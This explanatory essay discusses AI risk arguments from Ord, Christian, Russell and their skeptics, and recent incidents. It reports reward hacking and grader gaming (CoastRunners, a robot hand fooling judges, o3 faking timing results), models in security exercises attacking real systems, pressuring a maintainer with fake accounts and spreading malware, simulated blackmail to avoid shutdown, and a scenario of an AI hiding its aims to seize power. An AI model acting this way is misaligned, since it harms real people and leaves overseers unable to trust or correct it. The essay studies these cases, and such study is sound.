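Human empires end partly because rulers die and their successors want different things, but the machine Ord describes would have backup copies and would protect its reward function. A mind able to run the world might still revise its goals, as people do. When asked about this in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said he didn't see how a system could change its most fundamental goal, but he couldn't entirely rule it out because neural networks are so hard to understand. Even if its goals did change, the machine would not necessarily give power back.

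### Slow handover and misuse

Ord considers a seizure of power the most plausible existential risk from AI, but he notes that experts disagree and briefly names two others. In one, people gradually hand "an ever-increasing share of power" to AI systems, so inhuman values shape more and more of the future. In the other, people deliberately misuse AI.

By 2025 Ord had a fuller account of how people could gradually lose control. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he imagined AI systems that earn their own income and compete with people for work. People might keep getting richer while the systems got richer faster. For instance, if AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while people's grows by 3 percent, the systems will own half of all wealth after about 30 years. People will by then be 2.4 times as rich as at the start, so they may see little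 to complain about. After 45 years the systems will own about 91 percent.

No system in this example has lied or attacked anyone, and there is no obvious moment to switch the systems off. But the example assumes that AI systems can legally own property, which legislatures could forbid. If the profits went to the systems' human owners instead, the danger would be a concentration of power among those owners.

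People can misuse an AI even if its objective contains no mistake. Ord pointed out in the same interview that a system powerful enough to take over by itself could also do so for a person it obeyed. A head of state might command an army of drones loyal to him personally, or the leader of an AI company might ask a superintelligent system how to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence" separately from takeover by AI. Engineers could therefore make machines do what their operators want and still leave this danger in place, or even make it worse. By 2025 Ord was counting AI-assisted bioweapons as a separate scenario. He said that he didn't know which of the four scenarios posed the most risk, and that some attempts to solve one made others worse.

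### Why anyone would build it

Ord takes seriously the skeptical argument that researchers won't build a machine if they can see that it would destroy them. This argument gets stronger as more researchers accept the danger. He thinks it would be right if everyone were wise, altruistic and coordinated.

In practice people judge the danger differently, and the least worried can go ahead alone. Ord calls this the unilateralist's curse. Say that 20 groups are able to build a machine that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group builds it is

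1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

With five groups the chance is 41 percent, so it helps if few groups can afford to try. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the leading labs had come to depend on large corporate partners for computing power. He thought these companies understood the risks less well than the labs did and would push the labs into riskier releases.

Private gain can lead even worried people to proceed. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent might accept it in return for most of the benefits, although everyone else would face the same risk for a much smaller share. Governments can sometimes restrain such people within their own borders, but a country that slows down may fear that another will take the benefits instead. Ord wrote in 2020 that compliance with a treaty on AI would be even harder to verify than compliance with one on biological weapons.

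He has since become more hopeful about this. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argued that people dismiss verification after too little thought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, and proved it by sawing aircraft in half in view of the other side's spy planes. Ord suggested that the United States and China could destroy matching quantities of computer chips. He also argued that moral norms can restrain researchers without constant inspection, as they have with human cloning. Cloning is an encouraging precedent but an easier case, because it never had AI's potential for profit or military advantage.

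### What Ord kept from Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In the 2024 talk, Ord described the scenario he had focused on in *The Precipice* as the "classical threat scenario of Yudkowsky & Bostrom". Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. The description fits the second half of Ord's argument, in which an agent whose goals conflict with people's hides the conflict, gathers resources and takes permanent control.

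It fits the first half less well. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues began with Good's self-improving machine and said their institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In Ord's chapter, self-improvement is one of several ways a system might complete its takeover, and one of several reasons progress might be sudden. Ord's system also uses more familiar means of takeover, starting with hijacking computers. In his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that could act before a person had finished a thought, and discussed the power it would have with molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things atom by atom.

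Ord replaced the self-improving program with reward functions, which engineers were already using. Researchers can test whether real reward functions leave things out, which they could not do with a program that existed only in an argument. But evidence of flawed reward functions does not show that a machine could defeat everyone who opposed it. That claim remained about as speculative as in Bostrom's book, and Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk also depends on it.

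The argument could also go out of date because it was tied to current methods. By 2024 Ord thought it didn't directly apply to language models, which are not inherently agents. But in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he said reinforcement learning had since made them more like agents again.

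## The Alignment Problem: evidence from machine learning practice

When Christian began working full-time on his book in 2016, general readers could already find two kinds of warning about AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned of machines that might end human history, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* warned of unfair software that employers, lenders and courts already used. Christian told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that the researchers behind the two warnings seemed to be converging on the same questions. He wanted to describe their work on those questions.

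*The Alignment Problem* has nine chapters in three parts. The first part covers systems that make predictions, the second agents that learn from rewards, and the third ways for a machine to learn what people want. Christian deliberately put the familiar harms first. Readers who have never thought about advanced AI can see what is wrong when someone stays in jail because a program learned from the wrong data, and he hoped they would then see how a stronger system could make a worse mistake. He left out most of the debate with skeptics because he preferred to persuade people "by osmosis".

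Christian devotes little of *The Alignment Problem* to catastrophe. Early in the book, he compares AI developers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures a helper, gives it careless instructions and then scrambles to stop it. The final chapter, on uncertainty, deals with machines that resist being switched off. He mentions deception, which Ord's scenario depends on, only a few times and briefly. In the closing pages, Christian warns that people could lose control over events, but he has in mind models of every kind, including economic ones, that are used to help run the world even though they leave out part of it.

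### The pneumonia model

In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana's network was more accurate than the other programs his colleagues tried. One colleague, Richard Ambrosino, was training a program that learned readable rules, and he noticed a strange rule that classified patients with a history of asthma as low risk and recommended treating them at home.

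Doctors told the researchers that pneumonia patients with asthma probably did die less often than other pneumonia patients. The doctors considered asthma so dangerous in these patients that they often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention improved their chances of survival.

Some invented numbers show why this would have been disastrous. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care, 10 in 100 other patients die with ordinary care, and 25 in 100 asthma patients would die at home. The records contain the first two figures but not the third, because doctors never sent asthma patients home. A program that learned the records perfectly would rank asthma patients as the safer group and recommend sending them home, where five times as many would die as with intensive care.

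Caruana realized that his neural network must have learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in the network, and he argued against using the network on patients. Two decades later he had models that were both accurate and readable. They showed that, for the same reason, the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 seem to improve a patient's outlook.

More records of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. The program's objective was to predict deaths under the care that patients had received, but hospitals needed to know what would happen if they changed that care. In that sense the objective was wrong. However, the program only made predictions and did not act to achieve a goal in the world. The harm would have come from people who used those predictions to judge the effects of changing care.

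### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend.

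Both statements can be true of the same tool. Take two groups of 1,000 people with different reoffending rates, and a tool that flags the people it expects to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Other people the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged people who do reoffend | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
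| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and the same share of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. But someone in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who would not.

This follows from the different reoffending rates. If *p* is a group's reoffending rate, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

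false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

When *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, only the first factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which explains the fourfold difference. Several researchers, including the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, showed in 2016 that this conflict arises with any imperfect tool when the groups' rates differ.

A court could insist on equal false alarm rates. One way to get them would be to flag another 120 people in group B who will not reoffend. But then only half of the flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 80 percent in group A, so the same warning would indicate a different risk of reoffending in each group.

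Bad data can make the problem worse. Courts have records of arrests rather than crimes, and police arrest Black Americans for marijuana much more often than white Americans, although surveys find similar use. Better records might bring the two groups' rates closer together. But if some real difference remained, people would still have to choose between two reasonable ideas of fairness. Designers could state either objective exactly, but people want both.

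### The boat that never finished

The second part of the book contains its clearest examples of wrong objectives. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed a program with a high score would also race well.

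The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way around the track. The program still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally. Researchers call getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend *reward hacking*.

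Better data would not have helped here, since the program had correctly learned what the game rewarded. A less skilled program might never have discovered the lagoon, and so might have raced better.

### Reward shaping

Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward that matches the true task, such as one point for success and nothing otherwise, is often too rare for a program to learn from. A program that starts by moving at random may never succeed, so it never gets a point. Experts therefore add smaller rewards along the way, usually by trial and error.

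This is *reward shaping*, and animal trainers used it first. Christian tells how the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. Skinner waited to reward its first swipe at a wooden ball, but the pigeon never swiped. He then rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just looking at the ball, and required a little more each time. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of its box.

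A program can also learn to collect the added rewards without achieving the intended goal. In the 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for riding toward the destination but did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

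Suppose the destination is 50 meters away and worth 100 points, and the rider also earns 1 point for every meter it moves closer. Riding straight there earns 150 points. A loop that gains 3 meters and then loses them earns 3 points, because no points are deducted for moving away. After 51 loops the rider has 153 points, more than the direct ride would have earned, and it can keep looping.

The fix is to subtract a point for every meter lost, so each loop earns 3 − 3 = 0. A rider that reaches the destination still gets its 150 points, whether it took the direct road or wandered, because either way it gained 50 meters overall.

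Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. (The third author is the Russell who wrote *Human Compatible*.) Let Φ(*s*) be any number that measures progress in situation *s*, and let the added reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ be

Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over a whole journey the terms in the middle cancel:

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

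The total depends only on where the journey starts and ends, so no detour can increase it. If the program gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay, the added reward becomes γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). By the theorem, added rewards of this form never change which behavior is best, however badly the designers chose Φ. Any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make the wrong behavior best in some environment, so designers who use one need to know more about their environment.

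Christian drew a simpler rule from this, to reward states of the world rather than actions. He told Wiblin and Harris that his friend Tom Griffiths praised his small daughter for sweeping the floor, then watched her tip the dirt back out so that she could sweep it again. Griffiths should have praised the clean floor. The theorem, however, requires rewarding *changes* in state, so that a machine loses as many points for leaving a state as it earns for reaching it. If a cyclist instead earned points for each second it spent near its destination, which is a reward for a state, it would do best to stop just short and wait there, like the machine that stood still forever because it earned points for holding a key.

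The theorem also doesn't help when the designers' original reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that lacked the safe form, which suggests that a better-designed shaping reward would have fixed the boat's behavior. On OpenAI's account, however, the game had no separate reward for finishing. If designers had added only safe shaping rewards to a game with no other reward, the boat would have earned no more by winning the race than by sitting at the dock, so they needed to reward finishing itself.

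A program can also generate its own rewards. The Atari-playing program that impressed Ord scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders, swing on a rope and dodge an enemy before earning the first 100 points. Researchers later rewarded a program for seeing unfamiliar images, and it could then play most of the game. But when another group put a television screen in a maze, a program rewarded for novelty stopped in front of the screen and stayed there, because the changing pictures provided more novelty than the maze did.

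### The creatures that stayed by the trees

Dave Ackley and Michael Littman built a small simulated world in the early 1990s to study how evolution and learning affect each other. Its creatures moved around a grid, ate, hid from predators and reproduced. Each creature inherited a reward function that set how much it liked food, trees and so on, and it spent its life learning to get more of what it liked. Its young inherited a mix of their parents' reward functions with some random changes. Ackley and Littman started with random creatures and ran the world for seven million steps.

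Most of the successful creatures liked food and disliked predators, but their tastes had odd gaps. Some approached food only if it lay to the north. When the researchers filled these gaps, the creatures became so good at eating that they ate everything around them and starved.

Many creatures also evolved a liking for trees, which kept them alive by giving them somewhere to hide from predators. As they aged, they got better at staying near trees. Eventually they stopped leaving, ran out of food and died, a condition Ackley named "tree senility".

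A hypothetical creature must leave its tree at least once every 20 steps to find food, but its reward function favors staying. If it is young and strays by mistake on 30 percent of its steps, the chance that it stays put for all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If it is old and strays only 1 percent of the time, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The young creature found food because of its mistakes, so the same reward function became deadly only when the creature got good at following it.

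This is the book's best illustration of Russell's claim that an objective can be good enough for a weak system and dangerous in a stronger one. Someone who had watched only the young creatures would have seen nothing wrong. Whether anything failed depends on whether the standard is the old creatures' survival or reproduction, which is what evolution selected for. Tree senility began after the creatures had reproduced, so evolution never selected against it, and large populations of tree-lovers flourished.

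### Nine hundred comparisons

If designers are bad at writing rewards, a machine might infer them from human behavior. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, the method in Ord's example of a drone that watches a pilot. Researchers at Stanford used it to teach a real helicopter stunts that its human pilot had tried but failed to perform properly. The program inferred the intended stunts and flew them better than the pilot had.

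But behavior is an imperfect guide to what people want. A program that watches an alcoholic may conclude that the person's goal is to drink. Christian told Wiblin and Harris about someone he knew with an alcohol addiction who noticed that an app seemed to have learned which pictures held the person's attention. The theorem about shaping also shows that some changes to a reward function leave the best behavior exactly as it was, so nobody can tell from that behavior alone which version a person has in mind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the best behavior, and offers a framework for explaining why watching people at several tasks, or combining several kinds of evidence, narrows down the possibilities.

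In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to judge behavior instead of demonstrating it. Their best-known example was a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. It would be very hard to control all of Hopper's joints by hand or to describe a good backflip in numbers, but most people can recognize one.

The robot began by moving at random. A person watched two video clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices. If it gave the first clip a total score of *R*₁ and the second a score of *R*₂, it predicted that the person would choose the first with probability

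e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If two clips score 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 0.73. Training adjusted the scores whenever the person's choices differed from the predictions. Meanwhile, the robot practiced behavior that the reward model scored highly, which produced new clips for the person to compare.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot had about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip. They supplied the backflip comparisons themselves, so this example doesn't show how well the method works with people outside the team. In other tests they used paid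 contractors, whose choices were usually only slightly less useful than comparisons generated from the task's true reward.

Christian found this very encouraging because it let people convey something they could neither demonstrate nor define. He was less sure about scaling it up to questions such as which of two imagined newspaper front pages from 2030 describes a happier world.

The experiments also produced new failures. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally endlessly. People had to keep judging as the behavior changed, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot was safe only while someone kept updating its objective. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so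 that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. The method had rewarded behavior that looked right to the judge, and recent language models exploit the same weakness when they satisfy a grader without doing the task.

Developers have since used human comparisons to train chatbots, through reward models that score written answers. Christian later examined ten publicly available reward models with Kirk and other colleagues in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They posed questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models with similar training objectives differed substantially in which answers they scored highly. The models tended to overvalue common words, and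 their scores shifted with the wording of the question. Some also had biases about particular groups of people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful answers.

People rarely want one-word answers from a chatbot, so these tests may exaggerate how much the models would differ in ordinary use. But if two reward models built for the same purpose disagree, at least one is an inaccurate record of what people want. Learning the objective from people moved the risk of a mistake from the designers' formula to the reward model.

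### One problem or several

Christian started with a hunch that unfair software and dangerous advanced AI belong to "the same project", because in both cases people want a machine to do what they intend. Roughly half of the people he asked disagreed. Of his interviewees, he felt closest to Amodei in overall view, and Amodei told him early on that the two sets of problems were closely related even at a technical level.

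Perfect data and unlimited skill would not correct these systems' wrong objectives, and would often make them more damaging. The boat would circle its lagoon more efficiently, and the robot hand would fool its judges more often. The pneumonia model would predict deaths under existing care without error, but would still send asthma patients home.

Perfect data would have prevented other failures. In 2015 Google Photos labeled two Black people as gorillas, apparently because its training pictures included too few Black people. The objective also matters here to some extent. If training counts every error equally, it penalizes calling a person a gorilla no more than mixing up two breeds of dog. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Its software kept switching between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, and recalculated her path each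 time. Its training data had no examples of people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even the argument over COMPAS would end if a program could predict reoffending perfectly, because there would be no false alarms to distribute between groups.

"Alignment" therefore covers several problems. Better data can fix some of them, a court or legislature has to settle others, and only the cases with wrong objectives support Russell's prediction that the danger will grow as machines improve. Christian's claim holds up better for research methods than for the problems themselves. Ambrosino found the asthma rule because he could read his program, and researchers would like to be able to read an advanced system to find out what goals it has learned. Programs that recognize unfamiliar situations would also be useful on the road now and in more powerful systems later.

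Christian stretched the idea furthest when he called climate change an alignment problem. He argued that societies chose to maximize measures such as quarterly profits or income per person, left sea level out of the reward function, and got what they had asked for. Wiblin objected that people have long known about this omission and have failed to correct it because some groups benefit from the present arrangement and countries find it hard to act together. Christian said this was fair and that the same conflicts would probably affect advanced AI. He had planned a tenth chapter on machines that serve many people with different wishes, but he ran out of time and space.

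### From present harms to catastrophe

In 2021 Christian thought the field might be ready to retire thought experiments like the machine that turns the world into paperclips, now that it had so many real failures to discuss. The boat makes a better case than the paperclips that machines can follow an objective too literally, because it happened and anyone can watch the video. It is much weaker evidence for what Russell and Ord say comes next, because neither the boat nor any other system in these cases tried to stop its designers from changing its reward. Once people noticed what was wrong, they could correct the system or decline to use it.

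Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he expected AI to improve gradually, as an extension of existing machine learning, and that researchers seemed able to align the systems they had. He thought systems would eventually deceive people, but only after a long period of doing whatever worked without intending to mislead, as the robot hand had. He was more immediately worried that companies and governments were adopting models before they had good standards for using them, and that many of the models in *The Alignment Problem* were unlikely to change much once in use.

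Reviewers liked the book's reliance on practice. One looked for errors and kept noticing omissions that Christian addressed a few pages later. Another, who already knew most of the research, enjoyed learning how people had arrived at it but noted that Christian does not always explain how the older experiments relate to current worries about AI. A third pointed out that nearly all the evidence is anecdotal, though he thought it was enough to show that the dangers are real. Anecdotes can show that a kind of failure is possible, but Christian chose these because something had gone wrong or surprisingly right, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

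A reviewer who had looked for errors in *The Alignment Problem* called the book fantastic but rejected one step in the usual argument for catastrophe. The reviewer thought a superintelligent machine would not necessarily try to optimize the whole world. The example of a boat circling in a lagoon is no evidence that it would.

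## Would a machine that understands people still pursue the wrong objective?

The AI that steered a boat in circles around a lagoon in the game CoastRunners had no concept of a race. A machine able to outwit humanity would understand far more, because it would have to predict what people would believe and when they would fight back. Such a machine could surely also work out that people don't want to be harmed. Several prominent scientists think this undermines the argument for catastrophe, which seems to require a machine that excels at everything except understanding what its makers meant.

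### The skeptics' case

In a passage that Russell quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for the people who assigned them. Suppose a manager asks a new employee for more paperclips and returns to find the employee melting down the neighbors' cars. The manager would conclude that the employee had misunderstood the request, not that the employee was too intelligent.

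The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a broader objection in a 2019 reply to Russell in the New York Times. She argued that real intelligence can't be separated from common sense and values, so engineers could not build a machine with superhuman intelligence that lacked them. If she is right, a machine that carried out an instruction to an absurd extreme would have limited intelligence, and so probably couldn't take over the world.

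Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, were more concerned with motives. Pinker thinks stories of machines deposing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Their article started an argument on Facebook in October 2019, which a reader copied out under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In that argument, LeCun cited orangutans, which do not live in groups and show no wish to dominate.

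Brooks and Mitchell expect good behavior to come with understanding, so more capable machines should behave better even if nobody works on improving their behavior. Pinker and LeCun need only the weaker claim that competent designers can leave out or correct the causes of bad behavior.

### Knowing and wanting

Russell replies to Brooks that a machine may predict a harm accurately and still have no reason to choose another plan, if its objective leaves that harm out. He gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

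Ord gives a similar answer in *The Precipice* to skeptics who joke that the machine is smart enough to take control yet too stupid to see that nobody wants this. In his scenario the machine does see it, which is why it hides its aims. Ord thinks the real difficulty is that researchers don't know how to build a system that would respond to a conflict between its values and ours by changing its values rather than its tactics. Similarly, a con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to take the victim's money.

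These replies show that a machine could understand people and still be indifferent to them. Russell goes further and calls the behavior Brooks thought impossible "inevitable", but this follows only if the machine has a fixed goal separate from its knowledge and the best plan for reaching that goal does harm. A car's destination is separate from its driving skill because a passenger types it in, but children don't get their goals that way. A machine that learned about the world from people might absorb some of their values along with their knowledge, though philosophy can't settle whether it would.

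### The coffee robot on Facebook

Russell answers Pinker and LeCun with the coffee argument, which he put on Facebook in a simpler and more violent form. In that version, the robot has a button that switches off the human who might otherwise switch it off. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 1 − *p* to 1, so it presses the button however small *p* is.

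Zador objected that outside this model, attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot with probability *r*, an attack succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, so the robot should attack only if *r* is less than *p*, the probability of being switched off. With a 1 percent chance of being switched off and a 50 percent chance of losing the fight, it should leave people alone. Zador added that a robot powerful enough to win could protect itself more gently, for instance by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

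Zador's point about retaliation shows that a reason to attack can be outweighed, but the point gets weaker as machines become more powerful, because *r* falls. Alex Turner, a researcher who blogs as turntrout, complained that neither side saw that they should have been debating how likely it is that, given the objectives a machine might really have, seeking power would be its best strategy or it would learn to seek power.

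LeCun's main reply was that designers would put safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong. Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of errands, but another participant had already mentioned a goal that a machine never finishes, making as much money as possible on the stock market.

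LeCun offered his own company, Facebook, as an example of correcting an objective. It had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and dealt with them. The example supports both Russell's claim that competent people choose wrong objectives and LeCun's claim that people can replace them. But Facebook's algorithm did nothing to prevent its own replacement, so the example doesn't show whether people could replace a machine that tried to stop them.

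LeCun then listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and do so when bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train those objectives through ordinary interaction, much as parents educate children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that has a bad objective, is powerful enough to threaten humanity, and somehow can't be modified. Some skeptics also accept that the problem deserves study. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed "a few" because she thought existing AI was already causing more urgent problems.

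Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that the two sides might differ partly in how much safety they demand. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell might not. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of it would amount to 8 million expected deaths (0.001 × 8 billion). A person could therefore share LeCun's optimism about the likely outcome and still support a large research effort.

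### Models that know they are cheating

LeCun also told Russell that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Language models can now work on a task for hours without help. They have also learned from vast amounts of human writing and can describe in detail what people value. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a machine that understands people would still pursue the wrong objective, which they couldn't do in 2019.

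*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how these models behaved on programming and research tasks. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

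Instructions made little difference. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when METR told it to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money with a better score, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a comparable way.

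METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners boat, which had no information about what the game's designers intended. Ignorance does not explain o3's behavior on the timing task. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its conduct did match the user's intentions, and METR acknowledges that models may treat such tests as games in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. METR found cheating in only 0.7 percent of runs across its larger set of tasks, but in every run of one research task. Cheating was more common on tasks where o3 could read all of the scoring software, which may have drawn its attention to the shortcut.

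o3's behavior is evidence against the claim that a machine will do what people mean once it understands them. It is weak evidence for catastrophe, because the cheating was easy to spot and o3 openly described what it was doing. It also does not show that a high score was o3's goal in the way that fetching coffee is the goal of Russell's robot. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so it was presumably repeating behavior it had learned in training.

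### An attack the model had called harmful

A model's shortcuts extended beyond a simulation in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions outside the exercise affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

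Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had been mistaken, the incident would reveal little about whether understanding leads to good conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They sometimes let the model continue its task and sometimes stopped to question it.

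After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying, but the prohibition prevented an attack in the other 22, which information about the victim had not done.

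Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and conduct in six of the seven models they tested. The size of the gap depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

A model that gives the right answer when questioned may not consider the same question while it works. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Russell describes a machine that foresees harm and gives it no weight, but these models often seem not to have considered harm, though they may not have written down all their reasoning. The victim is no better off either way, but training a model to stop and check might help if it overlooks harm, and would not if it is indifferent.

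### Four more incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four other incidents, all in security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it, and they broke into real systems. The models in the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth differed in what they understood.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model convinced itself that it was working in a copy of the entire internet, then realized it was wrong and stopped immediately. Brooks would have predicted that it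 would stop, but the model kept attacking in most of the replays.

Mythos 5 again behaved the worst. It published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and it got into a security company's database. It repeatedly called its surroundings simulated, but when Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. In July the company had attributed the attacks to a sincere belief that the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have inferred what a model believed from what it said.

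People also talk themselves into acting against common sense. This is a problem for Mitchell's argument, because machines that acquire something like human common sense may acquire the same tendency.

These incidents support Pinker and LeCun on one point, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to evade oversight. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on machines wanting power, and the harm came from models that were trying to complete their assignments. None of them had to resist correction, so the incidents don't test the next step in his argument. In simulations, some models have blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, though *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this.

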